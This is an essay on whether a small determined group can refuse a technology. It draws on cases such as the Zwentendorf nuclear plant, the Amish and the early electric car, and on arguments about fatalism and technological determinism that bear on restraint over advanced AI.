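# Can a determined minority refuse a technological future?

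## What it means to refuse a technology, and how to tell whether it worked

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about 30,000 votes against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, in Lower Austria. The station never ran, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended the government's remaining hopes of starting it, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* by the House of Austrian History.

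People have long argued over whether a society can refuse a technology it could have, and whether a small group can bring that about for everyone else. Much of the recent writing comes from people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence and want to know whether anyone has ever stopped anything comparable. Their cases include weapons, power stations, medical trials and cars.

A technological trajectory is the course a technology takes: whether people develop and use it at all, and if so when, in what form and in what order. Refusal is a deliberate decision not to research, build, deploy or use a technology that one could pursue. A country too poor for a space programme has not refused one, nor has an inventor refused a device they never thought of. A determined minority is a group well short of half the relevant population that makes sacrifices to keep its position. The relevant population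 may be a country's voters or only the few hundred specialists in a field, so a determined minority can be as small as a dozen people.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, prefers the word "restraint". In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the academic law blog Verfassungsblog, he defines it as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Refusal is broader because it also includes temporary halts, research that scientists decline to do, and products that people decline to use.

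### Where refusal happens and what comes of it

Refusal can come at four points: research, development, deployment and use. Scientists and their funders can choose not to pursue a question. Governments and firms can leave a known idea undeveloped, as happened with the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, which Maas puts at some 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A finished machine can stand idle, as at Zwentendorf. Consumers can decline to buy a product. A few dozen people may be enough to stop a line of research, but once a product is on sale, the outcome depends on millions of separate decisions.

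Refusing a technology can succeed to different degrees. The weakest result is opting out, where the refusers do without the technology but everyone else keeps using it. Delay means the technology arrives later than it would have. Limitation means it arrives but stays within some bound of place, quantity or purpose. Redirection means the money and talent go into a different form of the technology. Lasting abandonment means everyone who could pursue it stops, and nobody takes it up again. The label depends on which group one considers. Italy's ban on nuclear power is abandonment for Italy but a fairly small limitation for the world's nuclear industry.

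The Old Order Amish, a Christian community of several hundred thousand people in North America, are the clearest example of opting out. Each congregation sets its own rules about what members may own, based mainly on how a new device would affect the life of the community. Most congregations forbid members to own cars or connect their houses to the public electricity grid, though many members will ride in a neighbour's car or run tools off a generator. They are a determined minority, and have kept this up for about a century despite giving up convenience and probably income. Yet the car and the grid developed, as far as anyone can tell, just as they would have without the Amish, who never set out to stop anyone else. Car makers and power companies did not need their business or their consent. The outcome may be different where refusers hold something that the others need, such as their labour,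 their votes or a scarce material.

The question of whether a determined minority can refuse a technological future involves three others: whether technology could take a different path, whether people could change its path by acting together, and whether a minority could bring that change about. Each arises only if the answer to the one before is yes, and people who say no often disagree about which question to answer no. A technological determinist, who holds that technology develops largely by its own logic, will say that no other path was ever possible. Someone else may think many paths are possible but still expect rivals to distrust each other too much to stop. A third person accepts that a whole electorate can shut a power station but doubts that a few hundred campaigners can.

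### Joy's call for relinquishment

The modern debate starts with Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In October 1999 he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. He expanded it into *Why the future doesn’t need us*, which Wired magazine published in April 2000.

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Few people could build nuclear weapons, because they required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He considered two other responses before settling on relinquishment. Leaving the planet would abandon most of the people on it, and the danger might well follow those who left. Defensive shields would take too long to build and could be as dangerous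 as the things they guarded against. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, and Joy saw nothing to stop it from attacking the biosphere instead. By relinquishment, Joy meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is refusal at the research stage with abandonment as the goal, which is about the most demanding combination of stage and goal.

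Joy's evidence that people could refuse a technology was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions. His explanation is that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so a country that develops them is doing research its enemies can use. An international convention followed in 1972. This is a good precedent, but it is only one case, the weapons had no market, and the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued its weapons program.

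Joy knew the comparison was weak on verification. It is harder to check that people have stopped when the forbidden work looks like permitted work, and he expected his three technologies to spread through commercial laboratories everywhere. He therefore wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for the trade secrets that inspectors would see, and a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, who would have to blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the website Extropy.org a month later, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Judging whether it is would need many precedents, including failures.

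### Two attempts to collect cases

Maas has compiled the broadest list of cases. In comments on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, he put it at about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper analysis. The list includes restraint that an actor chose alone, that several actors agreed on, or that outsiders imposed. Maas also rates each case, subjectively by his own account, on how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI.

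Maas's count of 160 covers technologies that failed to appear when they might have, so it is not a count of refusals. He acknowledges that the reasons include expense, bureaucratic infighting and political instability as well as, in a few cases, real concern about the risks. The sample in the Verfassungsblog essay includes both long delays and abandoned projects. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. Investors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned projects include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet called OGAS, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

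AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, began with a strict definition instead. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. The last condition excludes many cases, and Joy's own precedent seems to be one of them, because on his account the United States gave up biological weapons for its own security. The researchers included the condition because they want to know when ethical concerns, or risks to people with no recourse, can outweigh a large and concrete incentive, and a firm that stops to protect itself doesn't show that. They gather candidates from brainstorming, colleagues and earlier writing, pick a promising one, and work through a standard guide, recording among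 other things how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

As of October 2023, AI Impacts' catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, listed only three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Eleven more entries awaited investigation, including airships, fracking, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Biological weapons were also among the eleven, so AI Impacts may not read the American motive as Joy did.

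Together, the two collections provide a long list of cases, most of them unexamined, and a list of three that have been examined. Neither can be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has counted the technologies that people tried to refuse but got anyway.

### What a claimed success has to show

A group can refuse a technology only if it was feasible. Political scientists face a similar problem when they study countries that had no revolution or war. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advised them to count as negative cases only those in which the outcome was possible, and to set the rest aside as uninformative. This advice is sound but hard to follow. *Negative Case Selection*, a methodological appendix to a later study, warns that the principle works better for yes-or-no theories than for probabilistic ones. Feasibility is usually a matter of probability,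 and often the only way to determine it is to do the research that the refusers oppose.

A particular actor with a budget must also have had a strong incentive to go ahead; a benefit spread thinly over the public is not enough. The AI Impacts catalogue estimates that the world lost between one and ten trillion dollars, along with 100,000 to a million lives, by not running challenge trials for Covid vaccines. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Rick Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. He finds it unclear how much of the value Pfizer or Moderna could have captured, because demand for vaccines was not changing fast enough for a gain of two months to matter much to their sales. Over the three cases as a group, he cannot say whether the temptation was nearer ten billion dollars or a trillion, and he regards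 this as the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation.

The refusal must also be what stopped the technology, rather than its cost or a better substitute. Maas's sample includes Project Westford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit as an artificial ionosphere for radio signals. Astronomers protested, but communications satellites were starting to do the same job by then, so engineers had a reason to abandon the needles even without the protests.

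Cost is harder to separate from refusal, because refusal often works by raising the cost. Korzekwa holds that safety oversight has made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as is usual for a young technology. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa's account implies that even if nuclear power lost on price, its opponents did much to raise that price. The French figures he reproduces suggest that opposition and regulation don't fully explain the increase, since costs also began to rise at around the same date in France, which was far more welcoming to reactors, though they rose much more slowly.

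Finally, the refusal must have lasted, though how long depends on the claim. A delay can succeed even if the technology eventually arrives. The first Covid challenge trial, for example, took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the ordinary route. Claims of redirection or abandonment take longer to establish. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing. Maas counts this as a case of abandonment, but research on such machines continued elsewhere and thirty years later was among the best-funded in the world.

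Judging whether a refusal worked means estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is easier for Zwentendorf than for most cases, because the plant was complete, the government wanted it and the construction money was already spent.

### Forgotten successes and false ones

Even careful tests go wrong if the list of cases is skewed. Maas stresses that people forget successful refusals. History books cover terrible new weapons and the treaties that failed to prevent them, but give little or no space to weapons that a committee turned down. When records of a rejected weapon do survive, later readers tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the people who dropped it knew this. Both habits hide successes, and Maas concludes that people are too pessimistic about restraint.

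The opposite error is to count a technology as refused when it was never viable. Almost every abandoned project had an objector, and a researcher looking for refusals will be inclined to give that objector the credit. Maas's case for more optimism depends on forgetting real refusals being the larger error. Nobody knows whether it is, and the 160 candidates cannot settle the question because most have not yet been analyzed.

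The early electric car is a case where the two errors are hard to tell apart. When the US Census Bureau first counted motor vehicles, in 1900, manufacturers reported 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 with internal combustion engines (Rhodes, *Car Wars*, 2014). Within little more than a decade, the electric car had lost nearly all its market. Maas attributes this to local cultural preferences, arguing that buyers came to see the petrol car as more masculine and dreamed of touring. In a comment on the essay, Gietelink Oldenziel called the case suspicious and the explanation deeply implausible. He argued that batteries could not keep up with the combustion engine until lithium-ion cells came along, and he pointed to a roughly fivefold gain in energy density between 1990 and 2020. If he is right, the electric car lost for technical reasons, and Maas is wrong to treat its decline as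 a cultural choice.

The objection has some merit. Eisler (2017) reports in *Materials research super batteries and the technopolitics of electric automobility* that lead-acid batteries, the standard type in 1900, are limited to about 30 to 40 watt-hours per kilogram even today. Maas's version has some merit too. Rhodes reports that many women preferred electric cars, which were clean, quiet and easy to start, but that men generally made the purchase, and the rich men who bought the first cars cared more about touring the countryside than about short trips in town. But a car that cannot leave town is also a worse car for a man who wants to drive into the countryside, so taste and engineering are hard to separate here.

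The best evidence points instead to the slow spread of electricity grids as a key influence. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate what led manufacturers to choose one kind of engine over another. In a Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they add that electric cars cost more, but not in relation to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. (Rhodes gives 40 to 60 miles, on good flat roads.) In their model, if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, the balance would have tipped towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary on the study, gives a possible market share of 68 to 79% for the twenty-year case. These are counterfactual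 simulations, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely alternative was a divided market, with electric cars in town and petrol cars outside it.

Gietelink Oldenziel is therefore right that masculinity is a thin explanation, but too quick to put all the blame on the battery. Under either explanation, this was not a refusal. Manufacturers and buyers preferred a different car, and no one accepted a loss because they had decided the electric one should not exist. By the 1910s the industry had reached lock-in, where leaving an established path costs more than almost anyone will pay, without anybody intending it. The electric car is decent evidence that a technology's path can go differently, and that it may depend on something as mundane as when power lines reached people's houses. It is not evidence either way about whether anyone can change such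 a path on purpose.

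## Fatalism, and what it means for a future to be unsettled

Fatalism is the view that whatever is going to happen will happen regardless of what anyone does. If it is true of technology, refusing a technology is a waste of effort. The case of the electric car does not resolve this older doubt.

Fatalism in the everyday sense is the claim that a particular outcome will come about whatever people do. It is easy to confuse with two other ideas. Logical fatalists start from the claim that every statement about the future is already true or false, and infer that nobody can change what is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) defines determinism as roughly the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Even writers on the subject mix these up. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge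 of Fatalism* (2019) criticises an account that confuses fatalism with determinism, links it to God's foreknowledge, and equates it with the truism that what will be will be.

### The sea battle

The classic argument for logical fatalism appears in Aristotle's *De Interpretatione 9*. Suppose one person says there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another denies it. It seems one of them must be right. But if it is already true today that there will be a battle, the battle apparently cannot fail to happen. The same reasoning applies to every event, so nobody need deliberate or take trouble over anything. Aristotle thought this plainly false, because people do bring things about by deliberating and acting. He also pointed out that a cloak that will in fact wear out could have been cut up first. On the most common reading, he answers the argument by denying that statements about such unsettled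 matters are true or false in advance.

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, had a simpler answer. He accepted that predictions are already true or false but denied that this makes anything inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that, on his view, a prediction is true because the event happens, and its truth does not cause the event. Someone who said in 1977 that the Zwentendorf plant would never run was right, but only because of how Austrians voted a year later. If the majority had voted the other way, the prediction would have been false.

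This seems the better answer, since Aristotle's has the odd consequence that a prediction of an unsettled event isn't true when it is made, even if the event then happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the Grand National the next year. Most people would say he was right when he said it, and wouldn't conclude that the outcome was already fixed.

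### The Idle Argument

The fatalism that matters to a refuser has an argument of its own. Ancient philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. Cicero, in *De Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), sets it out with the example of an illness:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
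3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without the word "fated", if one says instead that it has been true, or false, from all eternity that you will recover. Applied to a technology instead of an illness, the argument is that the technology either will arrive or won't, whether or not anyone campaigns against it, so there is no point in campaigning.

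Chrysippus, who headed the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, yet he rejected this argument. He distinguished simple outcomes from joint ones. Socrates' death on a certain day is a simple outcome if he is fated to die that day whatever he does. But Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In these cases fate includes both the outcome and the act that leads to it. Recovering from an illness and seeing a doctor may be joined in the same way, and if they are, the first premise is false.

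A fatalist can rescue the premise by reading it as the tautology that if you will in fact recover, then you will recover, whatever you in fact do about the doctor. But then the conclusion no longer follows. As the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) points out, the tautology is consistent with the act being necessary for the result, and so not futile.

A version of the argument about wasted effort is harder to dismiss. Whether the technology is going to fail or succeed, the reasoning goes, its opponents would do better to stay at home and save themselves the trouble. This is sound where the opponents' actions don't affect the outcome, and wrong to the extent that they do. It was close to correct for a single Austrian voter in 1978, but badly wrong for the "no" voters taken together, since they decided the result.

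Under Chrysippus's distinction, a technology's arrival is never a simple outcome, because somebody has to develop the technology and put it to use. Blanket fatalism about technology is therefore false. But a technology's arrival may not depend on what any particular group does. The spread of the car was effectively a simple outcome for the Amish, since it would have happened whatever they did. The version of fatalism worth worrying about is that so many people are able and willing to build a technology that no group short of nearly everyone could stop them. This might be true of some technologies and false of others. Logic can't settle the question, and neither can the broader thesis of technological determinism unless evidence supports it.

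### Why determinism leaves deliberation its point

Causal determinism doesn't make the Idle Argument sound either. Even if the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, fixed every ballot that Austrians cast in November 1978, the causes of those votes still included the campaign, the arguments people heard and the decisions they made. It is also still true that if some 15,000 "no" voters had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on ancient theories makes the same point with a job offer. Someone who thinks an offer over and then accepts it may have been bound to do both, but it does not follow that they would have accepted without thinking. Deliberation is one of the causes of what happens, and people who weigh their options will probably choose better than people who act on impulse.

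Carneades objected to the Stoics that if an unbroken web of natural causes produces everything, then nothing is in our power, because having something in our power means being able to do otherwise. The Stoics replied that an act can be effective even if the person could not have done anything else. Philosophers still disagree about this, and it matters a good deal for praise and blame. A refuser can leave that question open, because she needs her refusal to change the outcome, and it can do so even if she could not have chosen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fatalism notes that although Chrysippus's reply shows that the Idle Argument fails, fatalism might still make deliberation irrational for some other reason.

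### Unsettled in the world, or only in our knowledge

Someone who calls the future of a technology unsettled may mean that the present state of the world allows more than one outcome, or only that nobody knows which outcome is coming. A fully determined world might still be unpredictable, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism does not depend on whether anyone, even a demon or a god, can predict what we will do. In a different kind of example, the ancient philosopher Carneades thought it had always been true that the Roman consul Marcellus would die at sea, but that even Apollo could not have foretold it, because nothing yet existed that would cause it.

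For a minority to refuse a technology, the outcome must be something people can change, not just something they don't yet know. A patient waiting for a blood test result doesn't know it and can't change it. If the battery really was what held back the early electric car, its makers' enthusiasm would not have saved it. When forecasters disagree about when a technology will arrive, that shows they are unsure, but not that anyone can change the date.

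A refuser also does not need the world to be undetermined. Epicurus tried to save human freedom by supposing that atoms occasionally swerve without a cause. But nobody can control a random swerve, so an outcome that depends on one is no easier to influence than an outcome fixed in advance.

A refuser needs the outcome to depend on what people do, so that the technology would take a different course if enough of them acted differently. This is a weaker requirement than indeterminism. Uncertainty matters mainly for motivation, because people who feel sure of the result have little reason to make an effort.

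### When belief in inevitability helps to cause the outcome

If an outcome depends on what people do, it can also depend on what they expect. The standard account is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. He describes a sound bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, that is rumoured to be insolvent. Each depositor tries to withdraw his money before the others do, and their withdrawals make the rumour true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a sociology handbook, notes that the bank is fictional, but Merton meant it to illustrate what happened to hundreds of real ones.

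Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief come true. Predictions about Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit, but public predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe. His example of war is closer to the case of technology. Two countries come to believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

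A belief that some technology is inevitable could work in the same way. Engineers with doubts would take the job anyway, investors would hurry to get in early, and legislators would prepare for the technology instead of asking whether to permit it. When it arrived, the people who had called it inevitable would seem to have been right. Merton also noted that the false prophet cites the course of events as proof. An inevitable outcome can look identical afterwards to one that people brought about by thinking it inevitable, which makes it even harder to judge what would have happened otherwise.

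The historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses a partial example in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium ore from Czech mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany could, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The fear of a German bomb helped to produce an American one, though the case does not quite fit Merton's definition because the letter was right about the physics.

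Zachary thinks that people talk about artificial intelligence as if it were similarly inevitable. He criticises a 2025 video in which the American senator Bernie Sanders takes for granted that the technology will be transformative and asks who will benefit and who will be hurt. Sanders proposes a shorter working week and higher taxes on the wealthy to change the result, so he is not a fatalist about everything. On Zachary's reading, Sanders treats the technology as an outside force but its social consequences as open.

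Does believing a technology is inevitable make people do less to oppose it? Zachary quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who hold that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history "has real consequences". This is plausible, but they assert it rather than measure it. A survey showing that fatalists campaign less would not show that fatalism was the cause, because people who don't want to campaign may adopt fatalism as an excuse. An experiment would have to make the technology seem more inevitable to some participants than to others, then test whether those participants were less willing to sign a petition, give money or turn down a job.

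The effect might even be the opposite. Merton mentions a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prediction fails. A warning that a technology is certain to arrive could likewise rouse the opposition that stops it. Gloomy expectations don't always fulfil themselves either. Merton studied a Pittsburgh housing project where half the families were black and half white. Only one in 25 of the white residents had expected the races to get along smoothly, and five times as many had expected serious trouble. Three-quarters of the most apprehensive later found that people got along fairly well.

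Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to break a self-fulfilling belief, and he put more trust in institutions that remove the reason for acting on it. Deposit insurance, for example, lets a depositor leave his money in the bank without having to trust every other depositor to do the same. American bank suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, then fell to 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws. Calmer depositors cannot explain the whole fall, since the other laws also mattered and many of the weakest banks had presumably failed already.

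### James on faith in a result

The philosopher William James had described a hopeful version of the same mechanism half a century earlier, in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896). A few robbers can loot a whole train of reasonably brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists, before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concluded that sometimes "a fact cannot come at all unless a preliminary faith exists in its coming". Synopsis Western Philosophy's *The Will to Believe by William James* highlights this line in its summary.

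The lecture, as given in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, also calls a hypothesis live if it appeals as a real possibility to the person considering it, and dead if it doesn't. Refusing a profitable technology may be a dead hypothesis for many of the people who could do it, so they never ask whether it would work. But whether a hypothesis is live depends on the person, and a live hypothesis may still be false.

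One objection is that hope does not make a thing possible. The mathematician W. K. Clifford told the story of a shipowner who believed, without sufficient evidence, that his ship was seaworthy. The ship sank with everyone aboard, and Clifford held the owner responsible for the deaths. *Take a Leap of Faith*, from the University of Notre Dame philosophy course God and the Good Life, contrasts this story with James's view. The owner's confidence did not make the ship seaworthy. Similarly, other countries' faith in the 1972 convention on biological weapons did not stop the secret Soviet programme, and may have helped to hide it if it made those countries less watchful.

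James can accept much of this, because he limits his thesis to "truths dependent on our personal action". Whether I will keep to a refusal next year is partly such a truth, and believing that I will may help me do it, but my belief has no effect on whether a battery can store enough energy. The train example falls in between, since a passenger who alone believes that everyone will rise gets shot. His faith helps only if the others share it or if his example moves them. The members of a determined minority can therefore reasonably put some faith in one another's persistence, which depends partly on their own. James's argument doesn't justify assuming that rival firms or governments will join them. They need evidence for that, or an arrangement that, like deposit insurance, makes it safe to hold back before everyone else has.

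## The argument that technology follows a fixed course

Technological determinists argue from history, not from the logical puzzles behind fatalism. They claim that inventions have arrived in much the same order, and soon after they became possible, regardless of who was working on them. If they are right, a group that refuses a technology only leaves it for somebody else to develop.

### Heilbroner's sequence

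Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) split this into two claims, that technology develops in a set sequence and that each stage shapes the society that uses it. He believed the first claim, that no society could reach the steam-mill without first passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first passing through electricity.

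Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technology follows a fixed course. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they work at the same frontier of knowledge. Most advances are also small steps. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. Finally, he thought many scientists could roughly predict what technology would be able to do in 25 or 50 years. This last point is the weakest, and Heilbroner himself cited a list of embarrassing forecasts.

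He explained the sequence by two constraints, knowledge and practical skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. A useful engine needed large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. It also needed other industries that could supply parts and adapt to the new machine, and those took a long time to develop.

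Heilbroner claimed less than many later determinists. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he warned against assuming that one machine had to follow another just because it did. He applied his sequence only to the technology of production, in societies that wanted to develop it. He also thought that a society's rewards influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country. They succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

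Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism" about the effects of technology. Steam-powered factories needed workers who kept to a strict timetable and managers to coordinate them, but the Soviet Union used much the same industrial technology as the capitalist countries under a different economic system. He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which technical change has accelerated but the institutions for controlling it are still rudimentary. If so, a group that wants to change a technology's course might do so by strengthening those institutions. The debate continued for decades, and *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprinted the article in a collection of thirteen essays.

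### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not require technologies to arrive in a fixed order.

The condition is about development in general. If a moratorium stops work on one technology while other research continues, development has not effectively ceased, so the conjecture implies that the moratorium will eventually fail or that people will get the same capability another way. The conjecture otherwise claims little. It sets no date, so a delay of five hundred years would be consistent with it, and it concerns capabilities such as flight, not particular devices such as the aeroplane.

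The conjecture is plausible because, over unlimited time, a ban has to hold every year but a developer has to succeed only once. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. But the risk may fall over time. If it is 10% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the ban has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. The conjecture therefore assumes, among other things, that no ban's risk of failure falls fast enough to let it last forever, which may well be true but which nobody has shown.

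### The Mechanize essay

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers may hold the water up for a while, but it will reach the valley floor. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. Their argument goes like this:

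1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody designed this "tech tree" of dependencies.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do.
3. Separate societies with similar problems and resources arrive at similar technologies, because there is often only one efficient solution.
4. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, people can delay or regulate it but cannot forgo it.
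5. AI that fully replaces human workers would offer such advantages.
6. So people will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

Neither side disputes that technologies depend on earlier ones. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's detailed reply to the essay, agrees that the internet could not have come before the industrial revolution. (Drago co-founded a rival kind of AI company, which builds models meant to serve individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest.) But dependence rules out only some orders. Telescopes require ground lenses and electric lighting requires generated electricity, but either lenses or generators could come first. If ten technologies have all their prerequisites in place and do not depend on one another, they could arrive in any of 3,628,800 orders. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason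 in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence.

### Simultaneous invention

Dependence alone therefore doesn't establish that technology follows a fixed course. The best evidence for that is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium by electrolysis. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the American patent office. Barnett and colleagues say that the office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, writes that Gray applied three hours before Bell. On either account, the world would have had a telephone without Bell.

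In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They found 148 cases between 1420 and 1901 by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. Because they were looking for multiple inventions, their list cannot show what share of all inventions were multiple. The sociologist Robert Merton thought the share was much higher than the record suggests, because researchers drop a project when someone else publishes first. Surveys give him some support. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work. According to Kelly, 46% said it had happened once or twice and another 16% said three times or more.

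The psychologist Dean Simonton later combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases. The numbers of cases with two discoverers, three discoverers, and so on followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events that have many opportunities to occur. Kelly concludes that who finds what is essentially random. This supports the idea that inventors are replaceable, but it also counts against the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. In a Poisson distribution with an average of one discoverer per idea (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 26% of ideas have two or more discoverers, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none. On this model, many available ideas go unfound for a long time while people keep finding others. The flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for five thousand years, may have been one such idea.

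Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, as an example of a technology that arrived soon after its prerequisites existed. They estimate that the necessary computing power became available only around 2020. This is one recent case in a well-funded field, and a determinist can explain any slower case by saying that some prerequisite must have been missing.

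Drago replies that simultaneous invention is unsurprising, since many clever people can look at one technology and see the next. He concludes that people shape technology through their decisions. This is true, but he gives too little weight to the fact that removing one inventor rarely stops an invention. A researcher who burns her notes will often delay it only briefly. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions, in which both parties could prove in 45% of cases that they had a working model within six months of each other. Such disputes tend to arise when inventions are close together, so the typical gap between inventors is probably longer.

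Still, people who invent the same thing separately usually have a lot in common. Hall and Héroult could both draw on published chemistry, and both lived in industrial economies with a use for cheap aluminium. If one of them had dropped out while the demand and the science stayed the same, the other would probably still have invented the process. That is little evidence of what would happen if every funder and government withdrew. Refusal by a determined minority falls between these two cases, and its chances depend partly on how many of the capable people belong to that minority.

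### Convergence between civilisations

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on a street grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. The essay compares this with vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus, which separately evolved similar camera-like eyes.

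The essay also lists the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but Drago gives a good counterexample. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but they did not use it for transport. The Maya had no carts, even though they built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long.

A common explanation for the lack of carts in Mesoamerica is that people there had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that they could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods on the animals' backs. He could have made more of Mesoamerican potters doing without the wheel too, since a potter's wheel needs no animal. But the example does less damage to the convergence theory than he thinks, because Barnett and colleagues claim convergence only where problems and resources are similar. If porters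 really were cheaper than carts in Mexico, the case fits their theory. It does refute the looser idea that people always use a principle they know. It isn't an example of refusal, though, since there is no sign that anyone decided against carts for fear of their effects.

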